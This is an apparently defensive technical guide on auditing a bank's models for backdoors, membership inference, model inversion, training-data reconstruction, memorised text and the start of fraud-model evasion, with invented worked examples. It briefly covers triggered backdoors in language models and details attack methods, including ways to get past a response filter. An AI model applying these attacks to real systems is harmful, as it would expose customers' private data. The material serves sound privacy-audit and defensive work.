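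Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features reliably detected triggered prompts, but turning them off rarely stopped the language change. Other features, in the information passed between the model's layers, could suppress it.

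Routine retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Tajalli and colleagues shifted the values in a quarter of the census columns for a quarter of the training rows, then retrained two backdoored neural networks. The backdoor's success rate fell to 19% in one network but stayed at 99% in the other. The poisoned rows were still in the training data, and a bank that retrains without finding and removing such rows may train the same backdoor into the next model.

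## Testing for membership inference

An attacker who already holds a record may be able to use membership inference to find out whether the bank trained a model on it, without access to the training data.

The yearly training set for the invented bank's card model contains all 120 million payments, so membership reveals little more than that someone is a customer. Membership matters more when a bank picks training records for a confidential reason. If it trains a model only on confirmed frauds, or on money-laundering alerts that led to a report to the authorities, a person's presence in the data means that the bank suspected them. US law forbids banks to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it as suspicious, but a model that leaks membership could reveal the same thing. Launderers have the most reason to test for membership, since they want to know whether the bank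 has noticed them, and they already know the details of their own payments.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attack that reliably identifies a few people in a sensitive dataset violates their privacy, even if it fails on everyone else.

### The game and the early attacks

Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the record with its true label, can query the model and draw more records from the population, and must guess whether the record came from the training set.

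The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true label. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold. But some records, such as ordinary supermarket purchases, get a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

In 2017, Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so can train another model to distinguish outputs for members from outputs for non-members. This attack still applies one rule to all records with the same label, however easy or hard each record is to classify.

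### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, adjusts for the difficulty of each record. It has five steps:

1. Draw many random training sets from similar data and add the record in question to half of them.
2. Train a shadow model on each set.
3. Take each shadow model's probability p for the true label and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a normal curve.
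4. Calculate the mean and variance of φ for the models trained with the record (μ_in, σ²_in) and for those trained without it (μ_out, σ²_out).
5. Query the target model, convert its answer to φ in the same way, and calculate

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the height of the normal curve at φ. If Λ is well above 1, the target model's output looks like that of a model trained on the record. The attacker guesses "member" when Λ exceeds a threshold.

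Two invented payments show the difference from the loss attack. Both variances are 1.

| Invented payment | Target's p | φ | μ_in | μ_out | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket purchase, legitimate | 95.3% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Odd gift-card purchase, fraud | 88.1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 90 |

The supermarket purchase has the lower loss, so the loss attack would pick it first, although the model would give almost the same answer if it had been trained without it. The gift-card purchase is the one that reveals its membership in the training data, because models trained without it give its true label a probability of only about 27%.

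Step 2 takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train new models for every new batch of records. A variant that needs less computation trains models only on data without the record and checks whether the target model is unusually confident about the record compared with them. In most of Carlini and colleagues' tests, this variant found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

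### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of customers with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time about every customer. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes 1,000 customers in every million, while the second is practically useless.

Auditors therefore report the attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members). Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks this way on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs.

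| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

In a similar test, the loss attack was right about only 48% of the images it was most confident about, the 1% with the lowest losses. The area under the curve (AUC), another common measure, has the same weakness as accuracy because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those too high to be useful to an attacker.

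Even an attack with a good true-positive rate can produce unreliable positive results when few of the people tested are members. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, 1% of whom are in a bank's suspicious-activity data, with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack correctly flags 100 of the 1,000 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 99,000 others, so a positive result is right about half the time. If half the people tested were members, as in most laboratory tests, a positive result would be right 99% of the time.

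An outside attacker also can't set the threshold precisely without knowing who the members are. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) made the attacker take the threshold from shadow models instead. They also trained the targets with ordinary measures against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data much better than new data. On a dataset of 197,324 shopping records with 600 columns each, the measures cut the attack's true-positive rate from 4.5% to 0.8% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%. Carlini and colleagues consider this dataset too simple to reveal much about real privacy risks.

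With a much stricter threshold and members making up 1% of candidates, average precision on the shopping records fell from 90% to 58%. The 58% figure is inflated because a run with no false positives counts as 100% precise. Precision calculated from the average true-positive and false-positive rates would be about 16%.

The records the attack flags also change from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. The attack flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 in all 12 runs. Ranking the images by score gave more stable results, so a bank that wants to find its most exposed records should rank them over several runs.

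### Results on tables

Boosted trees can leak membership too, and the risk depends heavily on their settings. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) ran LiRA with 100 shadow models against XGBoost, random forests and single decision trees. Deeper trees, more trees and smaller leaves all raised the risk. The riskiest settings were much the same on every dataset. For XGBoost, simple rules learned from one dataset identified these settings on the others with 91% to 97% accuracy.

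Avoiding those settings reduced model performance only slightly. On one dataset, excluding the riskiest random forests lowered the model's best achievable AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. A bank can remove such settings from its hyperparameter search before training any models.

In most cases, though, Preen and Smith couldn't show that the attack beat guessing at low false-positive rates. Of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings, only 451 gave a statistically significant result at the looser of two strict false-positive limits, and 97 at the tighter one. This is partly because their datasets were mostly small medical ones. In a dataset of 583 patients, a 0.1% false-positive rate is less than one person. None of the data was financial, so the results are more useful as a guide to settings than as an estimate of how much a bank's card model leaks.

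Tabular foundation models are easier to attack because they use the labelled examples as input for every prediction. Instead of training shadow models, the attacker can give the same pretrained model different sets of examples. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack on TabPFN with five small datasets. The table gives the attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

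| What the attacker can do | Sees labels only | Sees probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | 1.4% | 9.9% |
| Query it and add rows to the example table | 29.7% | 75.4% |

An attacker who sees only predicted labels but can add rows to the training table can test whether a record is already there by adding mislabelled copies of it and counting how many it takes to flip the prediction. Flipping it takes more copies if the table already contains the record with its true label. This fits Alparslan's finding that a genuine duplicate protected a row against a single poisoned copy.

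These figures allow ten times as many false positives as the worked example. If 1% of candidates are in the table, a positive result would be right about 43% of the time for the strongest attack and about 9% for the query-only attack with probabilities. An employee who can add rows can usually read the table too, so they don't need an attack. At the invented bank, an applicant is more worrying, because their past applications enter the merchant model's table but they can't see anyone else's. An applicant would struggle to add many mislabelled copies, so the strongest attack's 75.4% is better treated as a worst case.

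*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reports even less reassuring results for newer versions. In its privacy test, where an attack accuracy of 50% means perfect privacy, attacks on TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2 approached 100% accuracy.

### Results on language models

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA on pretrained language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using more than 4,000 trained reference models (another name for shadow models). The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing, when the models were trained in a single pass on an amount of text matched to their size, as is common in pretraining. Against a 140-million-parameter model trained in a single pass on less text than the matched amount, the attack's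 AUC reached 0.753.

Repeated passes through the training data made the attack stronger. For a model of the same size trained on the matched amount of text, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Fine-tuning often makes several passes through a small dataset, so a bank's fine-tuned model may be more exposed than the base model it started from. But at very low false-positive rates, where the attack's performance matters most, it sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

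Newer attacks on fine-tuned models do not require training reference models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that compares the fine-tuned model with its pretrained original. Both usually give high probabilities to words that are easy to predict, so the attack compares them where the fine-tuned model gets the next word wrong. It needs two forward passes (runs of text through a model) per query and outperformed earlier attacks in most tests. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts carefully chosen text in front of a record to estimate how much further training would improve the model's prediction of it. The improvement is small for records the model has already trained on.

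The success rates of membership inference attacks vary with the data and the training method, and many are modest. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports one test in which the best attack had an AUC of 0.72 but found only about 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

A model can also reveal membership without reproducing the text. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely members, 713 were members, but none could realistically be extracted word for word. A bank therefore needs a separate test for extraction.

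### When members and non-members differ for other reasons

Some published attacks appear to succeed because the members and non-members used to test them come from different periods. Researchers often treat text from before a model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members, so an attack can do well by recognising newer topics, without revealing anything about the training set. Hayes and colleagues point out that the reported AUCs for attacks tested this way have been about 0.8, while in controlled tests attacks often barely beat guessing.

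A bank could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it trains on payments from January to June and uses July payments as non-members. If a new payment app became popular in July, an attack could separate the groups by looking for the app. To check for this, the bank can train a classifier to tell members from non-members using only the records, without any output from the model under test. If the classifier succeeds, the audit needs better-matched groups.

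Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If a customer pays the same $12 subscription every month and the bank trains on 11 of the payments, the model's output for the held-out twelfth will resemble its output for a member. The attack will seem to raise a false alarm, although it has correctly detected that the customer's data was used in training.

### Running an audit

The bank first uses the attacker table from its threat model to decide what access to give the simulated attacker. For the card model, one test should give the attacker exact scores, which an API user sees, and another should give only approvals and declines. A worst-case test can give the attacker the true training data for building shadow models. If that attacker fails, weaker ones probably will too.

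Before training, the bank sets aside a random sample of records as non-members. If the harm would fall on a customer, it should sample customers and hold out all of their records, since an attacker can combine weak evidence from many payments by the same person. It then trains the reference models on random halves of the available data. Each record is in about half of the models, so the same models can be used to test every record. Hayes and colleagues found that going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

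Training 128 models on tens of millions of rows takes a lot of computation, so a quick first check is useful. Jebreel and Sánchez suggest dividing the average loss on test data by the average loss on training data. Their original CIFAR-10 model had a ratio of 71, although its accuracy on the two sets differed by only about six percentage points. After measures against overfitting, the ratio was 1.9 and LiRA found far fewer members. Preen and Smith also propose looking for trees whose leaves contain very few records. Models that failed their structural checks were nearly always vulnerable, but passing didn't guarantee that a model was safe.

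The audit report should give the uncertainty of each rate and show figures for rare groups separately. The next table shows results for the invented bank's card model, with the threshold taken from the reference models.

| Invented audit | Records tested | Flagged as members | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% | 2.7%–3.4% |
| Members: fraud at rare merchant types | 200 | 30 | 15.0% | 10.7%–20.6% |
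| All non-members | 100,000 | 100 | 0.10% | 0.08%–0.12% |
| Non-members: fraud at rare merchant types | 2,000 | 4 | 0.20% | 0.05%–0.51% |

The overall rate does not show that one group is five times as exposed. The bank needs to test many non-members because false positives are rare. With only 10,000 non-members, it would expect 10 false positives, and the interval for the false positive rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

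Planted records give a cleaner measurement because the bank decides at random which ones enter training. Suppose the bank writes 200 loan assessments for fictitious companies and adds a random 100 of them to the loan-checking model's fine-tuning set. After training, it ranks all 200 by the attack's membership score. If the model had memorised nothing, about 10 of the top 20 would come from the training set. If 19 do, the probability of getting 19 or more by chance is less than 1 in 100,000.

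Fictitious records tend to be unusual, so they test something close to the worst case rather than the risk to a typical customer. They can also cause the model to learn false patterns, so the bank should add them to an audit copy and keep them out of production. Carlini and colleagues note that techniques of this kind are used less than plain attacks because they require changes to the training pipeline. An audit also provides some of the evidence that the European Data Protection Board asks for in Opinion 28/2024 when a firm claims that its model is anonymous.

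### What differential privacy guarantees

An audit can show that a model leaks, but it can't rule out a better attack. Differential privacy limits every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The bank adds randomness to training so that no single record can change the outcome much. In the definition that *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) gives, a random training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

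Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the record and D′ be the same dataset without it. Let S be all the models that would make the attacker answer "member". The probability that training on D produces one of those models is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability for D′ is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

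TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With negligible δ, this gives the following limits at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column again assumes that 1% of candidates are members.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 91% |

At ε = 8 the formula caps the true-positive rate at 298%, which rules nothing out. The inequality can also expose a false privacy claim. If an attack achieves a 10% true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, ε must be at least log(100), or about 4.6, so a vendor's claim of ε = 1 for that model is wrong.

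The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Preen and Smith note that ε grows in proportion to the size of a group. If the guarantee covers single payments at ε = 1, it covers a customer with ten payments only at ε = 10. A bank that wants to protect customers has to limit how much each customer's whole history can influence the model.

### What it costs

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each step, the training program calculates every record's gradient separately, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to the sum. A separate calculation tracks how much ε the training has used. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), one pass through the data with DP-SGD takes 10 to 30 times as long as in normal training. DP-SGD doesn't work for boosted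 trees, which need a different private training method.

Wahdany and colleagues built a private alternative for tabular foundation models. Their method splits the example table into parts, much like partition-and-vote training against poisoning, and gives each part to a separate copy of the model. The copies vote on labels for artificial rows, the method adds noise to the votes, and the artificial rows with their winning labels replace the original table. On five small datasets, including one of German credit data, average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) fell from 76.7% without privacy to 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1, compared with 50% for guessing.

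None of the five datasets is about fraud, where the loss of accuracy could well be greater. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* cites research showing that the noise hurts accuracy most for under-represented groups, and only one payment in 1,000 at the invented bank is fraudulent. Each percentage point of lost recall costs the bank $12,000 a month, so it should measure the loss on its own data before it chooses a value of ε.

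The ε values that leave a model useful tend to be higher than those that give a strong guarantee. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes ε up to 1 as strong and up to 10 as reasonable, but ε = 10 sets no useful limit on attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate. A weak guarantee can still help a lot in practice. On the German credit data, LiRA did little better than guessing against Wahdany and colleagues' private version even at ε = 10. They tested only an attacker who couldn't add rows, so the result doesn't show that the model would resist stronger attacks.

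For the card model, it seems sensible to start with trees that overfit less and an audit, since these reduce accuracy only slightly. Differential privacy is easier to justify for a model trained on suspicious-activity reports, because even a few correct membership guesses would do serious harm. If no differentially private version is accurate enough, the bank can restrict the model to staff who are already allowed to read the reports.

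### Less detailed outputs and the limits of live detection

Returning less detail makes the attack harder. In Wahdany and colleagues' tests, hiding the probabilities cut the query-only attacker's true-positive rate from 9.9% to 1.4%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. It helped less against an attacker who could add rows and still found 29.7% of members from labels alone. The bank could give API users a risk band instead of an exact score, though this would make the API less useful to some clients, who use exact scores to set their own thresholds.

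An attacker can recover part of the hidden information by changing a record slightly and seeing when the label flips, but this takes many similar queries. Monitoring query patterns might catch that, but it is unlikely to catch an attacker who receives exact scores, because Jebreel and Sánchez's attack on the shopping records used a single query per record. The attacker trains the shadow models on their own computers, where the bank can't see them, and then submits one complete, realistic payment for scoring, just as a payment firm using the bank's API does thousands of times a day.

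## Testing for model inversion and training-data extraction

Model inversion is an attempt to obtain information the attacker lacks, whereas membership inference works only on a record the attacker already holds. Researchers use "model inversion" for at least four different results, so a bank that is told a model "resists inversion" should ask which of these the tester tried to produce.

| Result | What the attacker gets | Access needed | What the attacker must already know |
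|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | One missing field in a known person's record | Queries, sometimes the model file | The person's other fields, often the true label, and how common each value is |
| Class reconstruction | A typical member of a class | Exact scores or the model file | The name of the class and the input format |
| Record reconstruction | Rows close to actual training rows | The model file | The columns and their possible values |
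| Extraction of memorised text | Passages from the training text | Queries to a language model | Often the opening words or the format |

Vassilev and colleagues list reconstruction under predictive AI and data extraction under generative AI, each with its own identifier. A bank that runs both kinds of model needs to test for both attacks.

### From drug doses to faces

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "model inversion". The attack targeted a linear model that suggests a dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's background and two genetic markers. The attacker knew the dose that suited a patient and some of the patient's background, and used the model to infer one of the markers. The inference was correct up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing from the marker's overall frequency. A model trained to predict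 the marker did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack.

A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked decision trees that users had published on a commercial platform. One tree came from a survey that included a question about whether people had cheated on a partner. The downloadable file showed how many training rows had followed each path through the tree. Using these counts, the attack identified only 21% of the people who had cheated, or about 12, but with no false positives. On a larger survey about pornography, it identified only 0.7% of those who had answered yes, again with no false positives.

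They also reconstructed faces from a recognition model trained on 40 people. The attack started from a blank image and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image showed a particular person. For the simplest of three models, people shown the result picked the right person from a set of photographs up to 87% of the time. *The Secret Revealer*, by Jia and co-authors, later reported high success rates against deep neural networks, which earlier attacks had failed to invert convincingly.

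Class reconstruction is less of a privacy threat for most fraud models than for face recognition models. Each class in the face model was one person, so a typical member of the class looked like that person. The "fraud" class in the invented bank's card model has 120,000 rows a year, and a typical member would be a blend that matches nobody. The result would be more useful to a fraudster studying the model than to someone trying to learn about a particular customer. A model with one class per customer, such as one that recognises account holders by how they type, would be much closer to the face example.

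### Working out a missing field

Attribute inference against a bank's model needs little mathematics. The attacker scores each possible value of the missing attribute by adding it to the record, querying the model for the probability of the known label, and multiplying that probability by the value's frequency.

Suppose a payment firm can query the invented bank's merchant model. The firm knows everything about a past applicant except the owner's credit history, including that the bank later closed the account for fraud.

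| Owner's credit history (invented) | Share of applicants | Model's probability of fraud | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 10% | 0.080 | 52% |
| Late payments | 15% | 30% | 0.045 | 29% |
| Past bankruptcy | 5% | 60% | 0.030 | 19% |

The attacker would guess bankruptcy from the model's output alone. After weighting, the best guess is a clean history, but the estimated chance of a bankruptcy has risen from 5% to 19%. An attacker who repeats this for thousands of applicants and keeps only those with the highest estimates could compile a list that includes many real bankruptcies. Average accuracy over all applicants would not reveal this risk.

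The calculation assumes that credit history is unrelated to the other known fields, which is rarely true. If 20% of owners in this applicant's trade had been bankrupt and another 20% had paid late, the same model outputs would imply a 50% chance that the applicant had been bankrupt. But an attacker with those figures would already have put the chance at 20% without using the model. The calculation would work just as well for an applicant whose record the bank had never used in training.

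### The imputation objection

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argue that most published attribute inference amounts to imputation, the statistical practice of filling gaps in a record by looking at similar records. They trained neural networks on 50,000 hospital records from Texas and tried to infer whether each patient was Hispanic. The best attack that only queried the model was right 74% of the time. Imputation without the model was right 72% of the time, as was always guessing the more common answer.

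They then gave each attacker a list of 10,000 patients, about 28% of them Hispanic, and asked for the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. The attackers also had some complete records of other patients. The table shows the average number of correct guesses out of 100.

| Attacker | With 5,000 other records | With 500 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Imputation plus queries | 60 | 42 | 33 |
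| Imputation plus the model file | 64 | 51 | 50 |

The attacker with the model file looked for the ten neurons whose activity best tracked Hispanic ethnicity. This barely helped an attacker who already had 5,000 records, but it doubled the success of one with only 50. The attacker with 50 records got from the model the kind of statistical knowledge that a larger dataset would have supplied.

The attack revealed little about particular patients. When Jayaraman and Evans removed about 39 especially exposed patients from the training data and retrained the network, about 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 others became exposed. Differential privacy at ε = 1 cut the network's test accuracy from 46% to 30% without reducing the attack's success. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, but the attack relied on a pattern across thousands of records.

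In the warfarin study, an ε of 1 or less stopped the attack. But in simulated clinical trials, private models with ε up to 5 raised the risk of death and other serious harm by as much as 26% compared with standard care. The noise had damaged the pattern that both the attacker and doctors needed.

The objection fits the warfarin attack fairly well. The attack's accuracy was 22 points above guessing, but only about 4 points higher for patients in the training data than for others. With the survey trees, however, Fredrikson and colleagues found precision up to 70 points higher for people whose answers were in the training data. Those models did leak something about individuals, so the objection fits them badly. A bank therefore can't assume that either explanation holds for its own model.

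### Turning the objection into a test

The test must compare an attacker who has the model with someone who has the same public data but no model. It must also compare people in the training data with similar people outside it, whom the bank can choose in the same way as for a membership-inference audit.

At the invented bank, testers take 10,000 past applicants whose records are in the merchant model's example table and 10,000 whose records aren't. In each group, 500 owners have been bankrupt. The testers pick the 500 applicants in each group whose owners they think are most likely to have been bankrupt, first without the model and then with it.

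| Correct out of 500 (invented) | Without the model | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the example table | 110 (22%) | 205 (41%) | 19 points |
| Not in the table | 105 (21%) | 135 (27%) | 6 points |

The 6-point gain for outsiders measures what the model reveals about merchants in general. The remaining 13 points come from having an applicant's own record in the table, and the bank can reduce them by removing records or limiting their influence. If the testers had compared 41% only with the 5% expected from random guessing, they would have attributed to the model much of the accuracy that comes from ordinary statistics.

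The result depends on how much public data the testers have. Jayaraman and Evans would have found almost no leak if they had tested only the attacker with 5,000 records. A bank should run the comparison with both a small and a large sample, and record which attackers in its threat model could obtain a sample of each size.

Some researchers regard inference from general patterns as science rather than a breach of privacy. That is reasonable when the patterns are already public, because releasing the model adds nothing, but a bank's patterns usually aren't. If an employer or insurer learned from a bank's model that a certain mix of small payments goes with a gambling problem, it could apply this to anyone whose payments it can see, including people who have never banked there. Those people can't protect themselves by withholding their data from the bank, since the bank never had it.

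The legal test in the European Data Protection Board's opinion on anonymous models is whether someone could obtain data about people in the training set. A model might therefore pass and still help others infer facts about people outside that set. A bank can reduce this harm by restricting who uses the model, or by dropping a sensitive field that adds little accuracy.

### Rebuilding rows from tree models

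An attacker can reconstruct training records without starting from a known person. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) rebuilt whole training sets from random forests, using only what the popular library scikit-learn stores in the model file.

The file records how many training rows of each class reached each point in each tree of the forest. One tree might show that exactly two defaulters were under 30 and had missed a payment. Another might show that three defaulters had high credit limits. Neither count shows whether the two groups overlap. The attack gives the counts to a constraint solver, a program that searches for a set of rows consistent with all of them.

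Ferry and colleagues tested this on criminal records, census data and Taiwanese credit-card customers. Each row of the credit-card data had 22 yes-or-no columns, and the label was whether the person would default. They trained each forest on 100 rows, matched the rebuilt rows to the real ones as closely as possible, and measured the share of values that were wrong. The error fell to zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests when every tree was trained on every row.

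By default, though, scikit-learn trains each tree on a random resample in which some rows appear several times and others not at all, which hides how often each row was counted. The attack still recovered most of the data, but the error levelled off above zero. With 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver found no consistent answer for the card customers within its time limit in four of five runs.

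Larger training sets also take longer to rebuild. Without resampling, rebuilding 100 card customers from such a forest took 165 seconds on average, and the time grew at most roughly with the square of the number of rows. At that rate, 10,000 rows would take up to 19 days, and the invented bank's 120 million rows up to about 7.5 million years. This crude extrapolation suggests that a small model trained on suspicious-activity reports is a far more realistic target than the card model.

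The card model is also a different kind of ensemble, made of boosted trees. A boosted tree normally stores a score at each endpoint instead of a count for each class, so this attack doesn't carry over directly. Ferry and colleagues left other ensembles to future work, so they did not test whether boosted trees are safe. An attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the merchant model's records, because anyone who copies its example table already has them.

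Differential privacy makes reconstruction harder, but less than people often assume. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, attacked forests whose counts contained random noise. Their solver used the known value of ε to search for the rows most likely to have produced the noisy counts. The table shows results for 100 card customers and forests of ten trees, each five tests deep.

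| Privacy setting | Share of values wrong |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 32% |
| ε = 1 | 24% |
| ε = 5 | 18% |
| ε = 10 | 16% |
| ε = 30 | 13% |
| Random guessing, no model | 26% |

At ε = 0.1 the attack did worse than guessing, but forests with that much noise often predicted no better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Gorgé and colleagues conclude that every useful private forest leaked training data, but in their detailed results a few forests with one tree or 30 trees beat the same-answer rule and gave the attacker no advantage.

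Random guessing is also too weak a baseline. The guesser didn't know how common each value was, so some of the attacker's advantage at ε = 5 may come from general knowledge about card customers rather than knowledge of these 100. A fairer test would give the guesser a separate sample of customers to learn from. This problem doesn't affect the zero-error results on unprotected forests, because general statistics can't reproduce every row exactly.

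### Memorised text and the exposure measure

A language model has memorised a passage when it gives those exact words a much higher probability than it would have without training on them. In the clearest cases, the model reproduces the rest of the passage when prompted with its opening words. Repetition is a major cause, because each extra copy of a passage and each extra pass through the training data raises the probability of the same words again.

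A useful test checks whether the model reproduces the parts of the bank's loan assessments that vary, such as names, amounts and reasons for refusal. The assessments share a template, so a model that completes a standard sentence about lending policy has leaked nothing.

Exposure measures memorisation of a planted record, even when the model never prints it. Carlini and other colleagues introduced it in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). Suppose the bank puts a random six-digit code into an invented assessment: "The reference for this facility is 402917." After training an audit copy of the model, it ranks all one million possible codes by the probability the model gives them in that sentence. Then

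exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | The code is the model's first choice |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | A list of 1,000 candidates instead of a million |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | Nothing, since chance alone would put the code about here |

A mid-range exposure value can still matter. A list of 1,000 candidates greatly helps an attacker who can check guesses automatically, though it is little use to one who gets three login attempts. About one code in 1,000 will reach an exposure of 10 by chance, so the bank needs to plant many codes and assess them as a group. To save computation, it can rank each code among 10,000 random alternatives, but this caps exposure at about 13.3.

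Planting codes different numbers of times shows how much repetition the model tolerates.

| Copies of each code (invented) | Codes planted | Median exposure | Codes the model completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 16 | 40 | 19.9 | 31 |

Given these results, the bank should worry about any real detail that appears four or more times. A company that applied for credit every quarter for four years would appear in 16 assessments.

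Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoor scanner also extracts memorised text from fine-tuned models, but they measured how many backdoors it found, not how much ordinary text leaked, so the bank has to test extraction itself. It can give the model the first 50 words of each of 1,000 assessments, 500 from the fine-tuning set and 500 held back from it, and count how often the model supplies the correct name or amount. Running the same prompts on the base model shows which answers are predictable without the fine-tuning data. Each prompt needs many attempts with random sampling, because an output that appears on average once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly appear in 5,000.

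### Running the audit and choosing controls

An audit can follow the same order for every model:

1. List the sensitive fields and passages, and note who can query the model and who can copy its files.
2. Decide which of the four results would harm someone. For the card model, class reconstruction can probably be left out.
3. Run each remaining attack with the access a real attacker would have, then again with the model file as a worst case.
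4. Repeat the attack without the model and on people outside the training data.
5. Report how many people the attack exposes with high confidence, as well as its average accuracy.
6. Apply a control and run the same attack again, changed to take account of the control.

Step 6 matters because a control can stop one version of an attack and leave another working.

| Control | Mainly helps against | What it leaves open |
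|---|---|---|
| Remove names, account numbers and sensitive fields the model doesn't need | Record reconstruction, text extraction | The remaining details may identify someone or predict the missing field |
| Remove duplicates and train for fewer passes | Text extraction | Reworded copies, and unusual records that the model memorises from one copy |
| Return labels or rounded scores | Class reconstruction, attribute inference by query | Attackers who combine many queries, and anyone with the model file |
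| Restrict the model file and remove stored row counts | Record reconstruction, attribute inference from the file | Authorised staff, hosting companies and old copies |
| Filter the model's responses | Text extraction | Rewording, translation and changed formatting |

When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, the query-only attack no longer produced a recognisable face. They did not test an attack adapted to rounding. Rounding also does not hide general patterns, which an attacker may learn from another dataset.

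Deleting the row counts from a random forest removes the information that the reconstruction attack used. But scikit-learn's forests use those counts to turn votes into probabilities. A forest that stores only the majority class at each endpoint can't average probabilities across its trees, which may lower its accuracy. Auditors may also want the counts, so the bank can keep a full copy of the model for them under tighter access and deploy the reduced one.

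A response filter compares each answer with the fine-tuning text, or looks for patterns such as account numbers, and blocks any match. An attacker can get around it by asking for the digits as words or the passage in French. If the filter blocks only answers that match a real assessment, a refusal also confirms that the assessment exists. A filter that blocks every account number, real or invented, reveals less, but loan officers who need to see those numbers will want an exception.

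## Testing for and detecting adversarial inputs

Using an adversarial input to get past a trained model is also called evasion. A fraudster starts with a payment x that the model would block and looks for a feasible version x′ that solves

maximise v(x′) − c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < τ

Here v is what the altered payment is worth to the fraudster, c is the cost of the changes, f is the model's score and τ is the threshold for blocking. When the changes don't affect the payment's value, the fraudster's best option is the cheapest feasible change that brings the score below τ. If even the best x′ leaves no profit, the model can be fooled but fraudsters have no financial reason to do it.

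A simplified score is easier to follow here than the invented bank's boosted trees. Suppose

z = −6 + 0.005 × amount + 0.4 × payments in 24 hours + 1.5 for a new device

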